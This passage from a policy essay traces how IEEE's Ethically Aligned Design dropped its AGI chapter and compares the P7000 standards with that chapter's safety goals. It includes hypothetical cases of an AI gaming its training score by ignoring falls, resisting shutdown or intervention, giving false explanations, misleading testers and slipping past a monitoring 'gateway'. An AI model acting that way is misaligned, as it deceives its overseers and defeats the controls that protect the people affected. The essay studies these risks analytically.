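3. The loss mattered, because engineers and officials ended up paying less attention to catastrophic risk than they otherwise would have.

Nobody seems to have made this argument about Ethically Aligned Design in particular. The readers who mocked parts of Version 1 complained instead that silly chapters would discredit a good one. The parts of the argument come from more general writing about AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing human extinction, warns that safety techniques which work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create "a false sense of security". The argument also reverses Alan Bundy's complaint that worrying about smart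 machines distracted people from dumb ones.

### Counting pages

In Version 1, the IEEE Global Initiative devoted 7 of the 80 pages of committee chapters, or 8.8%, to the chapter on AGI. In Version 2, that chapter had 10 of 244 pages, or 4.1%. The First Edition has 273 pages of chapters but no chapter on AGI.

Between the two drafts, the AGI chapter grew by almost half, but its share of the report fell by more than half. It would have needed 21 pages to keep its original share. Most of the fall came from the addition of five new chapters, which raised the total from eight to thirteen. The average chapter grew from 10 pages to about 19, and even if the AGI chapter had grown just as fast, its share would have dropped to 5.4%.

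A falling share sounds like neglect, but nearly every other subject in Version 1 suffered the same thing.

| Subject in Version 1 | Pages in Version 1 | Share | Pages in First Edition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 7 | 8.8% | 19 | 7.0% |
| Embedding values | 14 | 17.5% | 29 | 10.6% |
| Research and design methods | 13 | 16.3% | 16 | 5.9% |
| AGI and superintelligence | 7 | 8.8% | 0 | 0% |
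| Personal data | 12 | 15.0% | 14 | 5.1% |
| Autonomous weapons | 12 | 15.0% | 0 | 0% |
| Economics and humanitarian issues (later sustainable development) | 9 | 11.3% | 29 | 10.6% |
| Law | 6 | 7.5% | 71 | 26.0% |

Only law's share of the report grew. The share given to design methods fell by almost two-thirds, although the whole point of the initiative was to get ethics into design. Personal data's share fell by about as much, yet control over one's data became one of the eight general principles. The decline in superintelligence's share from 8.8% to 4.1% is therefore poor evidence that IEEE cared less about the subject, and mostly reflects the report getting longer.

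The two zeros are another matter, since no amount of growth elsewhere can reduce a chapter to nothing.

Page counts are also a crude measure of attention to catastrophic risk. Counting the AGI chapter's seven pages overstates that attention, because the chapter never mentioned extinction and Version 1's summary of it looked forward to "unprecedented levels of global prosperity". Counting only those pages also understates it, because the weapons committee warned in the same draft that automation in weapons encourages "rapid escalation of conflicts". Between nuclear powers, such escalation could be as catastrophic as anything Bostrom described. Together the two chapters fill 19 of Version 1's 80 pages, nearly a quarter, and the First Edition has neither chapter.

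Little about catastrophic risk remains at the front of the final text, where a busy official would look. The introduction, executive summary and acknowledgements of the First Edition use "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" twice each, always in the AGI committee's name. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in these sections. The summary lists harms that people warn about, beginning with privacy and discrimination. It comes closest to catastrophe when it mentions threats to critical infrastructure and "possible negative long-term effects" on how well society fares, a phrase that would understate human extinction.

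(Version 1 had also thanked MIRI by name for its "seminal efforts", as a delighted reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *IEEE released the first draft of their AI ethics guide*. The First Edition's acknowledgements do not thank MIRI. They do not thank any other outside organisation either, so this was hardly a snub.)

The first premise is thus half right. The subject kept roughly the same space from one draft to the next, then lost all of it at once in 2019. "Dilution" is a slightly odd word for such a sudden loss, and the argument depends mostly on the 2019 decision.

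### What became of the three missing chapters

IEEE left out three chapters, on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (formerly "mixed reality"), "for timing reasons", but might still publish them.

IEEE did release one of them, "Extended Reality in A/IS", on 19 May 2020, almost fourteen months after the First Edition. When Kent Bye, who hosts a podcast on virtual reality, asked Havens about it the following month, Havens said that "there were still some updates being made to it" and that it was still very much a part of Ethically Aligned Design.

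Although the chapter had missed the deadline, IEEE then set up a separate activity to continue its work, with white papers on subjects such as anonymity and virtual clones. It invited people from its standards groups on virtual and augmented reality to take part.

More than seven years after the First Edition, neither of the other two seems to have followed it into Ethically Aligned Design. IEEE names four areas of work for the renewed Global Initiative, agreed in 2023: possible standards for generative AI, toolkits for industry and government, a community of "AI Safety Champions", and a campaign to publicize the 7000 series. It also promises a report on moving from "risk framing" to a "Safety First Principle". IEEE is clearly willing to use the word "safety", and the list is open to additions, but it includes neither AGI nor the old chapter.

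### Why IEEE left the AGI chapter out

IEEE says the missing chapters were left out because they were late. If that were the only reason, they should have been published once they were finished, and they should have been the newest chapters, which had the least work behind them. The extended reality chapter fits both expectations, since it was new in Version 2 and appeared a year late.

Lack of time does not easily explain why the First Edition had no AGI chapter. The chapter had been through two drafts and a round of comments by the end of 2017. The deadline for comments on Version 2 passed in May 2018, over ten months before the First Edition, and the committee did not have much criticism to work through, since only seven of the first 37 submissions dealt with the chapter. Four other chapters that were new in Version 2 (on affective computing, classical ethics, policy and wellbeing) were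 ready in time. The AGI committee may have been slow because it was small. It listed six members in Version 1, all with other jobs, while Havens told Bye that a chapter usually had about 12 to 15 experts. But slowness in 2019 does not explain why there was still no chapter in 2026.

A second possibility is that IEEE was nervous about the subject. A cautious institution would hold back topics on which its members disagree and publish uncontroversial ones when they were ready. This explanation fits the outcome very well. Two of the three missing chapters were about superintelligence and autonomous weapons, and IEEE later published only the third, which was about virtual reality.

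Other evidence also suggests that IEEE was nervous. In January 2017 Artificial General Intelligence Inc. told IEEE that its "umbrella thinking" produced "nothing more than hype and fear". This criticism would have been especially unwelcome because IEEE had launched the initiative partly to reduce fear of AI. Version 2's summary called AGI "alleged". Reviewers of the First Edition had to consider whether each chapter kept IEEE neutral in areas where it might become active.

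None of this is conclusive. Read literally, the neutrality test was a bigger obstacle for weapons than for AGI. Version 1 had said there were "no standards for design assurance verification" of autonomous weapons, and a missing standard is an obvious place for IEEE to become active, whereas nobody was about to write one for superintelligence. In the First Edition, the IEEE Global Initiative also applied the word "alleged" to the "autonomous capacity" of machines in general, so the word may reflect an editor who distrusted all big claims about machines. IEEE had also published the AGI chapter twice with its name on the cover, which suggests it did not find the subject embarrassing.

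The authors may have lost interest. If so, one would expect them to drift away from the initiative and not to protest when the chapter disappeared. Formally, they were still involved. The First Edition lists Bourgon and Mallah as chairs of the AGI committee and thanks them for its "ongoing work". Mallah, who supported the chapter, also sat on the initiative's Executive Committee, as did Winfield, who was sceptical of it. But no public protest from the authors has come to light. Their organisations, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, had never treated the chapter as more than a minor item in their annual reviews, and both had plenty of other work in 2019.

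Loss of interest also best explains the years since. Finishing a chapter takes someone who badly wants it done, and extended reality had Havens, the initiative's executive director. He described himself to Bye as "an augmented reality geek since like 2011, or even earlier" and said he kept urging colleagues in AI policy to pay more attention to the subject. Nobody in a comparable position seems to have felt that way about corrigibility.

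Finally, other topics may have crowded out the AGI chapter, but there is no sign of a page limit that would have forced a choice between subjects. The report has 71 pages on law, and ten on superintelligence would have made it less than 4% longer. People's time could have run short, because all the chapters needed checking at once. By Havens's account, some 900 people looked over the final text before its release. A longer chapter could have taken priority over the AGI chapter, but nothing in IEEE's description of the process suggests that this happened.

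The most likely explanation combines three of these. The review of a disputed chapter ran past the deadline, IEEE felt no urgency to finish it, and the authors had higher priorities than pressing for it. "For timing reasons" would then be accurate but not very informative, because reviewers' objections can also make a chapter late.

### Whether breadth was to blame

The second premise holds only if the report's breadth caused the omission. Of the four explanations, only crowding clearly meets that condition, and it has the least support, which weakens the argument.

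If caution was the real reason, a short IEEE report on superintelligence alone would have needed approval from the same institution, with nothing else in it to make it worth publishing. The breadth of the two drafts may even have protected the chapter, since an organisation can more easily tolerate seven awkward pages in a 136-page document than a document made up only of those pages. If the authors were slow or bored, a separate report would have had the same problem.

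Breadth might also have hurt because the reviewers checked the chapters for consistency with one another. The initiative's new vocabulary suited a chapter on personal data much better than the AGI chapter, which had "artificial" in its title twice. The AGI chapter also discussed goals and optimisation in the language of a different research community. Making it match the rest would have taken a rewrite, which a separate report would not have needed. This explanation is sensible and is the most promising argument for the second premise, but it remains a guess because IEEE did not explain how the consistency test affected any particular chapter.

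### What readers lost

IEEE keeps all versions of Ethically Aligned Design available, so an engineer who wants the advice on buffer overflows and review boards can still download it.

The AGI chapter lost standing in the First Edition. The IEEE Global Initiative turned the other committees' "candidate recommendations" into plain recommendations, but not the AGI committee's. A doctoral student who wants to convince a sceptical supervisor that corrigibility is a serious subject can still point to Version 2, but the supervisor can now answer that IEEE left the chapter out of the final version. For that student, the omission may be worse than if IEEE had never touched the subject, though the acknowledgements give timing as the official reason.

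*ARCHES* warns about false security, which suggests a more direct harm. Suppose the "gateway" that checks the night robot's actions against strict rules works for years, and the maker then puts the same gateway around a far more capable system, which finds a way past it. An engineer who had read only the general chapters would have had little reason to expect this.

The First Edition is open to this criticism because it calls for human control without explaining why control might fail. Its principle on human rights recommends keeping systems always subordinate to human judgment and control. The summary of its law chapter calls for "rules and standards that ensure effective human control" over decisions that should never be left to machines. Both are good recommendations, but the First Edition dropped the AGI chapter, where IEEE had told engineers that a capable system might have a reason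 to resist control and that the time to deal with this was early in development. Without that chapter, a reader could easily conclude that control only requires writing the right rule and fitting the right switch.

This is a real loss, though its size depends on how many people would have read the chapter and acted differently. There is no good evidence that many did when it was in the drafts. The third premise is that the omission made engineers and officials pay less attention to catastrophic risk, which requires that the chapter had led them to pay some. The optimistic case for including superintelligence also lacks evidence that the chapter influenced its readers. If it changed almost nobody's mind, publishing it did little good and dropping it did little harm.

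### Compared with what?

The chapter would not have existed without the initiative, so the 8.8% share is not a useful starting point. Compared with IEEE never starting on AI ethics, the chapter's two drafts, which total 17 pages, are a gain. They are a loss only compared with IEEE publishing something on catastrophic risk by itself, which it never showed any sign of wanting to do.

The researchers could have spent their time elsewhere, and many had better outlets. They had their own institutes, the Asilomar conference, the Future of Life Institute's grants, and a growing technical literature that already included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. To influence the few hundred people building advanced AI, a paper those people would read was worth more than a chapter in an IEEE draft. The researchers themselves therefore had little reason to regret the loss of the chapter. The loss mattered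 more for the power engineers and civil servants they had gone to IEEE to reach, who were never going to read *Concrete Problems*.

Others would reject the idea that breadth does any harm. Two months before Version 1 came out, Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people who worry about short-term and long-term problems face the same opponent, a field that builds AI for its own sake. He thought both groups would struggle while researchers concentrated on making systems more capable. On this view, a privacy lawyer and a MIRI mathematician were natural allies, since both wanted developers to think about the consequences before they built anything, and Karachalios wanted much the same.

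*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) goes further and argues that tying safety to human extinction does harm. It may put off researchers who come to the subject from another direction, mislead the public about what safety work involves, and lead people who do not believe the predictions to resist safety measures they would otherwise have accepted. The paper supports this with a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, which found a great deal of concrete safety work on current systems. Such work can go on without any mention of superintelligence. Examples include adversarial robustness (keeping a system reliable when it is given hostile inputs) and interpretability (finding out how a system reaches its results). The AGI committee had asked for both in different terms, when it wanted systems to fail gracefully under attack and operators to understand a system's reasoning.

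The dilution argument relies on a definition of AI safety that *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the "Catastrophic Conception", the view that AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Someone who defines safety that way will think that IEEE removed the subject in 2019. The paper argues against any sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other kinds, and someone who agrees will find safety throughout the First Edition, in its demands for evidence of effectiveness, precautions against misuse and competent operators. Even *ARCHES*, which is entirely about extinction, treats fairness, accountability and transparency as problems that "could eventually become matters of existential safety" if AI grows powerful enough, because a badly governed technology becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

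These are good reasons to put both subjects in one report, but much weaker reasons for a report that covers only one. *AI Safety for Everyone* calls for a conception of safety that includes the full range of concerns, and catastrophic risk is one of them. Someone who liked the mixture in Version 1 therefore has as much reason to regret the First Edition as someone who wanted a report only on superintelligence.

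The same difficulty affects the hope that ordinary ethics will lead people on to the larger dangers. In *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, an online discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, one participant thought that talk of near-term ethical issues might make academics more willing to discuss technical ones. The participant compared this to effective altruism, a movement in which many people started out with global poverty. They doubted that talk of poverty had hurt the cause of preventing extinction, and recalled someone writing that the movement was one of the few groups from which MIRI could draw supporters. The example is fair, though it rests on one person's recollection. Effective altruism could lead people from poverty to AI risk because those who came for the poverty charities met others in the movement who were worried about AI. Someone who opened Version 1 to read about privacy had a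 similar chance of coming across the AGI chapter, which came just before the one on personal data, but a reader of the First Edition has no such chance.

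## Whether IEEE's standards carried the safety concerns forward

IEEE could have carried the AGI chapter's ideas forward through the P7000 series of standards projects, which the Global Initiative had also started. A standard can do more than a chapter in a report because a hospital, for example, can write it into a contract and check whether the supplier has met it. If IEEE had turned the AGI committee's advice on objectives, shutdown and review boards into standards, the gap in the First Edition would matter much less.

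These are the main standards and projects in the series. IEEE puts a P before the number of an unfinished project and removes the P when the standard is published.

| Number | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | Published as 7000-2021 |
| 7001 | Transparency | Published as 7001-2021 |
| 7002 | Data privacy | Published as 7002-2022 |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Published as 7003-2024 |
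| 7005 | Employers' use of workers' data | Published as 7005-2021 |
| 7007 | A shared vocabulary for ethical robotics | Published as 7007-2021 |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Published as 7009-2024 |
| P7009.1 | Intervening when a system behaves anomalously | Pending |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | Published as 7010-2020 |
| 7014 | Machines that imitate empathy | Published as 7014-2024 |

None of these standards is about AGI or superintelligence, but they did address a gap. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found "little, if anything" about autonomy or uncertainty in most existing standards, although autonomy is both most useful and most dangerous in uncertain situations.

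### IEEE 7000, step by step

To conform to IEEE 7000, a company must follow a set process and record what it did, but it decides for itself, within limits, which values its product should serve. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain the method clearly in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Till Winkler was a member.

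The company must first let a wide group of stakeholders take part, set aside enough time and money, and have the support of its top managers. It also appoints a "Value Lead", who knows enough moral philosophy and engineering to translate between the two. The whole team shares responsibility for ethics, so the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics".

The team then explores the context of use by going to see where people will use the system. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who analysed a system for tracking the location of elderly customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list of ethical principles that included privacy, and decided that privacy was the main ethical challenge. The other group had no list, but visited the shop and talked to customers. These students decided that the most important value was helpfulness, because a customer who shares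 her location can get an assistant to come to her. Value Leads should therefore make sure that nobody starts from a ready-made list. (The eight general principles of *Ethically Aligned Design* are a ready-made list.)

The next step is to find out which values are at stake. The team and the stakeholders answer three questions, each based on a moral theory:

- Utilitarianism: which values would the system help or harm if people used it on a large scale?
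- Virtue ethics: how would it affect people's character in the long run?
- Duty ethics: which of the team members' own principles does it affect that they would want to preserve in society?

If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a question based on it. This addresses the criticism of Western bias more practically than naming more philosophers in an introduction.

An assistant's character can matter even when the product is trivial. In 2017, when an American told Amazon's Alexa "I am so sad," it replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle them. The Russian company Yandex's assistant replied, "No one said life is a fun event." A child who grows up with one might learn something different about sadness from a child who grows up with the other, and quite possibly neither company had thought about it.

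The team sorts the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the particular qualities people associate with them, such as not having their recordings sold. It adds anything that the law or the philosophical literature covers but the stakeholders missed. Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values by seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society and whether the company is using people merely as a means. They also consider existing laws and guidelines, so a shop that ranked helpfulness far above privacy would probably have to move privacy up.

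Spiekermann and Winkler write that teams do not treat core values as trade-offs. That is hard to accept, because people rank things when they expect to have to choose between them. When the night robot detects a thud behind a closed bathroom door, privacy and safety conflict, even if the team doesn't call it a trade-off. A ranking at least makes the company decide in advance, and in writing, which to put first.

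The team then turns each value into requirements, identifies what could prevent the system from meeting them, and designs a safeguard against each threat. For critical values such as health, it also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, chooses safeguards to match, and records the risk that remains. The team also has to tell stakeholders how it dealt with their concerns. It keeps a "Value Register" that links every value to the resulting requirements, threats and technical features, so that people can later find out why the system works as it does.

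### A value, a requirement and a test

Suppose the maker of the night robot is deciding how to handle video recordings. The core value is privacy, and one of its qualities is informed consent. Spiekermann and Winkler give a requirement that fits this case, that users can consent easily, with instantly accessible information that laypeople can understand.

The maker needs a number to make this testable. It might require at least 18 out of 20 residents to be able to say, after a one-minute explanation, who can watch the recordings and how to stop them. One threat is that many residents cannot read the robot's small screen. As a safeguard, the robot should read the explanation aloud and accept a spoken answer.

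The maker then tries this with 20 residents, and the robot fails the test because only 14 answer correctly. If the explanation was confusing, the engineers can rewrite it. If the six who answered incorrectly have dementia, a better explanation may not help, and the home will have to involve a relative or a nurse. Spiekermann and Winkler stress that some requirements call for changes to the organisation rather than the technology. For example, a help button in a shop is useless without staff to answer it.

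### Case studies and influence

In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, innovation management students identified 54 ways its platform could harm people's values and 63 ways it could promote them. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development does. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method meant an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would "definitely use it again".

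These results are encouraging but weak. The evaluators had helped to create the method, and students did some of the work. The evaluators counted the harms that people thought of, not the harms that the finished product caused or avoided, so the results don't show whether teams fixed the problems they listed.

Disappointingly, the telemedicine company had already settled its business purpose by the time it tried the method, and its managers had little interest in changing that purpose. The AGI committee had warned that safety may be difficult to add late because of how the technology works. In Vienna the obstacle was the managers, but both problems are reasons to start early.

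A company that follows IEEE 7000 also needs suppliers who will give it access to their systems, and Spiekermann and Winkler admit that many will not. This difficulty has become more serious since 2022. If the night robot depends on a language model that its maker rents from a large AI company, the maker may have no way to find out how that company trained it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Adoption brought the standard to the attention of organisations that routinely buy and build to ISO standards, though it does not show that many of them use it.

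*Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, published in 2019, warns that companies and organisations may use standards to "promote their own position and offering". The clearest influence on IEEE 7000, however, was academic. Spiekermann had outlined value-based engineering in a 2016 textbook, and helped to lead the group that made it a standard over the next five years. This was not improper, since most standards begin with somebody's method and this one had to pass a ballot, but the people who know most about IEEE 7000 also have a professional interest in its success.

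### What IEEE 7000 does about badly specified objectives

IEEE 7000 helps with the AGI committee's first concern, because a team that has asked residents what they care about and written down the answers is less likely to choose the wrong objective.

The method helps less with getting the system to pursue the right goal. It relies on engineers being able to build a value into a product, as they can in the fashion shop with a big green help button. They can't add honesty to a learning system that directly. They choose the training data and a way of scoring the results, train the system, and then see what it does. They might write "report every fall" in the Value Register and still end up with a robot that has learned to ignore falls because it gets a better score that way.

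A good test could show that this robot's training had gone wrong, so the process has some value even here. But the team would still need a better way to train the robot.

### A scale for transparency

IEEE 7001 is the most concrete standard in the series. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it defines measurable, testable levels of transparency for objectively assessing how far a system complies. Alan Winfield, who had been sceptical about superintelligence, chaired the group that wrote the standard.

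The standard has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. This makes sense because these groups need different things. A resident might want to know why the robot came into her room, while an investigator wants a record of what its sensors detected at three in the morning. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. For users, the levels are roughly these:

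| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A guide to how the system works, with examples of what to expect |
| 2 | Interactive training, so the user can practise |
| 3 | A short explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | A short answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

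Suppose the night robot comes with a clear manual and a simulator for the nurses. It also has a button that makes it explain its last action ("I came in because I heard a fall"), but it cannot answer questions about what it would do in other situations. It scores 3 for users. If it keeps no record of its actions, it scores 0 for accident investigators. The nursing home can use these scores to compare robots, or tell suppliers in advance the lowest scores it will accept.

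Level 4 comes closest to the kind of transparency the AGI committee wanted, because a nurse can ask what the robot would do if it found a resident on the stairs. However, she can only ask about situations she has thought of, and the robot's answer may be wrong. It might say it would call for help, then do something else when it finds somebody there. Testers can stage some of these situations and compare the robot's answers with its behaviour, but they cannot stage them all. A high score is therefore better evidence that people can get explanations than that the explanations are true.

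### Voluntary standards and certification

In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) makes the most common criticism of the series, that nobody has to follow it. He contrasts the standards with the European Union's binding AI Act and thinks that voluntary frameworks may not be able to deal with systemic risks on a large scale.

This criticism is only partly right for the night robot, because a nursing home can make IEEE 7001 compulsory for its supplier by requiring level 3 in the contract. But a buyer needs some bargaining power to insist on that. A company that builds a very capable system for its own use has no buyer, and the AGI committee was most worried about that kind of system.

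Fisher and colleagues define certification as a decision by an independent body that a system complies with the rules. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, from 2020, mentions that IEEE SA had recently begun to develop a certification programme for the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, which IEEE now calls CertifAIEd. Assessors examine a product for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, and a company whose product passes receives a mark it can show to customers. The mark is similar to the trademark that James Isaak proposed in the comments on Version 2, though without his idea that search engines should favour the holders.

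Certification makes it harder for a company to judge its own systems too favourably, but a company that expects to fail can choose not to apply. IEEE's certification programme also does not assess whether a system would resist shutdown. It would be unreasonable to expect this, because nobody has a reliable test for assessors to use.

### Bias and well-being

IEEE 7003 deals with algorithmic bias. Developers draw up a "bias profile" recording whom the system affects, how well the training data represent those people, and how they will watch for changes after release. For the night robot, writing this profile should bring up the problem of residents who are hard of hearing. The maker would count how often the robot enters their rooms without an answer and compare that with the figure for other residents.

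This standard also took a long time. IEEE authorised the project in 2017, and its group was still responding to comments when the fail-safe standard came out in July 2024, according to mu, a contributor to an online discussion group who had attended a few of the fail-safe group's meetings.

IEEE 7010, on well-being, is only a recommended practice. Its users choose indicators from areas such as health, community and satisfaction with life, collect data from the people an AI system affects, and use the results to improve the system. This is better than relying on national statistics, but a nursing home using the practice would still have to decide what to do when two indicators conflict.

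Neither document has much to do with the AGI chapter, except that a measure of well-being can become a badly specified objective. If the maker trains the robot to raise residents' scores on a daily question about their mood, the robot might learn to ask only after lunch, when people are cheerful. Well-being indicators are fairly safe for people to use in judging a system, but much less safe for training it.

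### Fail-safe design

IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design, is the closest of the published standards to the AGI chapter. A fail-safe mechanism brings a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land by itself, because a crash could cause a fire or an explosion.

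They also describe a robot arm for catching space debris. Researchers deliberately introduced faults, and software monitoring the arm as it ran detected them. The tests also showed that requirements the arm seemed to meet in simulation could cause trouble on the physical hardware.

Emil Vlad had pointed out in the comments on Version 2 that stopping is not always safe. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines engineers' terms for the alternatives in cars. Roughly, a fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a fault, a fail-degraded system carries on with reduced performance, and a fail-operational system carries on as normal. A night robot can usually stop where it is, but if it stopped in a doorway during a fire, it could block people's escape.

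The project began with aims similar to the AGI committee's. Its authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), expresses concern about systems that "remain operational" after a malfunction and harm users, society or the environment. It promises developers and operators "clear technical criteria to terminate unsuccessful or compromised operations". It also promises procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system can fail safely, "on a scale from weak to strong".

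A buyer could have used that scale to compare two robots, as with IEEE 7001, and a regulator could have used it to set a minimum. But the finished standard's scope, as described in IEEE (2024), repeats the first and last sentences of the 2017 text almost word for word and omits the sentence about the scale.

IEEE does not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that nobody knew how to build such a scale for every kind of autonomous system. In 2026 Farrell and colleagues, some of whom had worked on IEEE 7009, still listed standard scoring methods among the things their field should produce over the next ten years. They described IEEE 7009 as "initial guidance".

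### Seven years of drafting

IEEE authorised the fail-safe project on 15 June 2017 and expected to finish it by October 2019. It approved the standard in May 2024 and published it that July, according to IEEE (2024). Researchers at Google had posted the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, three days before IEEE authorised the project, and hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot by the time the standard was published.

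*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* names the fail-safe project as the applicable standard, but because of the delay, there was still nothing to apply in 2020.

Most of the nearly seven years spent on IEEE's fail-safe design standard went on working out what to write. That would have been slow under any rules, because volunteers were trying to cover products ranging from lightly to heavily regulated. The voting rules, which set quotas and require an answer to every objection, account for little of the time. Wallace reports in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* that the ballot ran from November 2023 to March 2024, about four months.

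Slow drafting matters more in AI than in most fields because an IEEE standard stays active for ten years. IEEE 7000 was published the year before ChatGPT was released and could remain active until 2031. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* points out that a standard's vocabulary reflects the time when it was written and often becomes obsolete.

The complaint about paywalls applies less to IEEE's 2024 standard, because IEEE gives the text away through a programme for its standards on AI ethics and governance. The German standards institute DIN sells the standard from €73.90, which would put off a student or a small charity, but only people who do not know about the programme need to pay.

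### A system that is not broken

Ken Wallace, who chairs the fail-safe group, has published a list of the literature behind its work. Wallace's *7009X EB* contains 505 sources, some of them for the follow-up project P7009.1. They include official reports on the Piper Alpha oil platform fire, the first Ariane 5 rocket and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, as well as hundreds of reviews on subjects such as fault detection, software testing and nuclear safety. (One is a spoof from a medical journal, a review that looked for randomised trials of parachutes and found none.)

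No title on the list mentions corrigibility, AGI or superintelligence, although the list is missing a few titles. The closest is a survey of trust between people and autonomous systems. Its title begins with a line that the computer HAL says in *2001: A Space Odyssey* while trying to talk an astronaut out of disconnecting it.

Wallace warns that a source on the list may not have influenced the standard. The group may also have discussed things that no title mentions. Still, the list is good evidence that the group belonged to a tradition of safety engineers who study things that break. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) attributes the failures of autonomous systems to environmental stresses, the systems' inadequate models of their environment, and worn components.

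The AGI committee was instead worried about harmful behaviour that training rewards. A robot that has learned to ignore falls because this improves its score has no worn parts and may have an excellent model of the nursing home. A monitor that looks for departures from normal behaviour may not detect the problem either, because the robot has behaved this way since it arrived.

The pending project, P7009.1, which IEEE authorised in November 2024, comes a little closer to addressing the safety concerns. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), it will define capabilities that give people a basis for intervening when a system behaves anomalously. Judging by Wallace's list, the group is studying how hospitals, airlines and chemical plants learn from accidents and near misses. It is also looking at remote attestation, a way of checking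 from a distance that a machine is still running the correct software.

Attestation could help with one of the committee's concerns, since it might reveal that an intruder, or conceivably the system itself, had changed the software. That would give people a reason to intervene, but it would not make the system corrigible, because a capable system might still resist the intervention.

Engineers in the nuclear industry have a partial answer. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for inspecting radioactive areas, with a safety system that runs in parallel with the control system and has to be physically separate from it. The safety system can still act if the robot's main software goes wrong, whether the software is faulty or has learned a bad goal. This is an advantage over methods that look only for faults. The approach depends on the designers having thought of every way the main software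 could affect the safety system or the people in charge of it. That is easier for a small wheeled robot than for a system with internet access.

### What could have become a standard

Every one of the AGI committee's main goals has some counterpart in the series, though some of the matches are poor.

| What the AGI committee wanted | Nearest counterpart | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified objectives | IEEE 7000 | Helps people state what they want, but not train a system to pursue it |
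| Understandable reasoning | IEEE 7001 | Good on access to explanations, weaker on whether they are true |
| Graceful failure | IEEE 7009 | Close for faults and harsh conditions |
| Corrigibility | P7009.1 | Covers intervention, but apparently not a system that resists it |
| Review boards | The Value Lead and stakeholders in IEEE 7000 | Poor |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Monitoring under IEEE 7000 | Poor |

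The standards match the safety concerns well on subjects that engineers already understood. People had been designing machines to fail safely for more than a century, so volunteers could collect that knowledge and agree on how to apply it to robots. Nobody, including MIRI, had comparable experience with corrigibility.

IEEE was therefore right not to write a standard on corrigibility. A requirement is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system meets it. If IEEE had published one, companies would probably have fitted an off switch and claimed to conform, and their customers would have felt safer than they were. Farrell and colleagues found that existing standards are poorly suited to any system that adapts and learns in an open environment, and expect broad acceptance by regulators to take more than twenty years. Their report covers drones and care robots, which are easier cases than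 a system that might deliberately mislead its testers.

This defence does not work for review boards. Hospitals and universities had used impartial boards for decades, so IEEE could have found plenty of people who knew how to choose the members, what to show them, and how to handle disagreements. Yet IEEE 7000 does not include the impartial board the AGI committee wanted. Its Value Lead guides a project from the inside and stakeholders give their views, but the company's own managers take part in the ranking and the company makes the final decisions.

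Under IEEE 7000, a team can start a new analysis when monitoring shows an unexpected effect on people's values. This is sensible, but it is different from agreeing on triggers before a training run, as doctors do before a drug trial. A standard could have required a company to name its triggers in advance in a dated document and keep it, even if people disagreed about whether superintelligence was possible.

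A recommended practice on review boards would have been enough, without a full standard. IEEE produced one on well-being, even though well-being is hard to measure exactly. Anyone can propose a project, including the members of the AGI committee, so IEEE is not solely responsible for this gap. The practice would have been voluntary, and some AI companies would have ignored it. But companies that said they followed it would have had to show somebody outside the company who sat on the board and what would make it meet.

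## How AAAI dealt with long-term risk, from the 2008–2009 panel to the AIES conference

AAAI, the society of AI researchers, took up long-term risk eight years before IEEE did. It had no standards arm. It runs conferences, publishes papers and occasionally asks a group of senior researchers for their opinion. It is a good comparison for IEEE because it dealt with the same subject by other means and with some of the same people.

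### Why AAAI called a panel in 2008

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was AAAI's president in 2008. He commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, who later helped write IEEE's AGI chapter.

AAAI asked the panel to consider the "nature and timing" of future successes in AI, including machines that might match or surpass human intelligence. It also wanted a response to the fear that people could lose control of such machines, a fear it connected with I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge. Good, a statistician, had described an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a better one. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, had written that AI was heading inevitably for a "singularity", a period of enormous change that nobody could stop.

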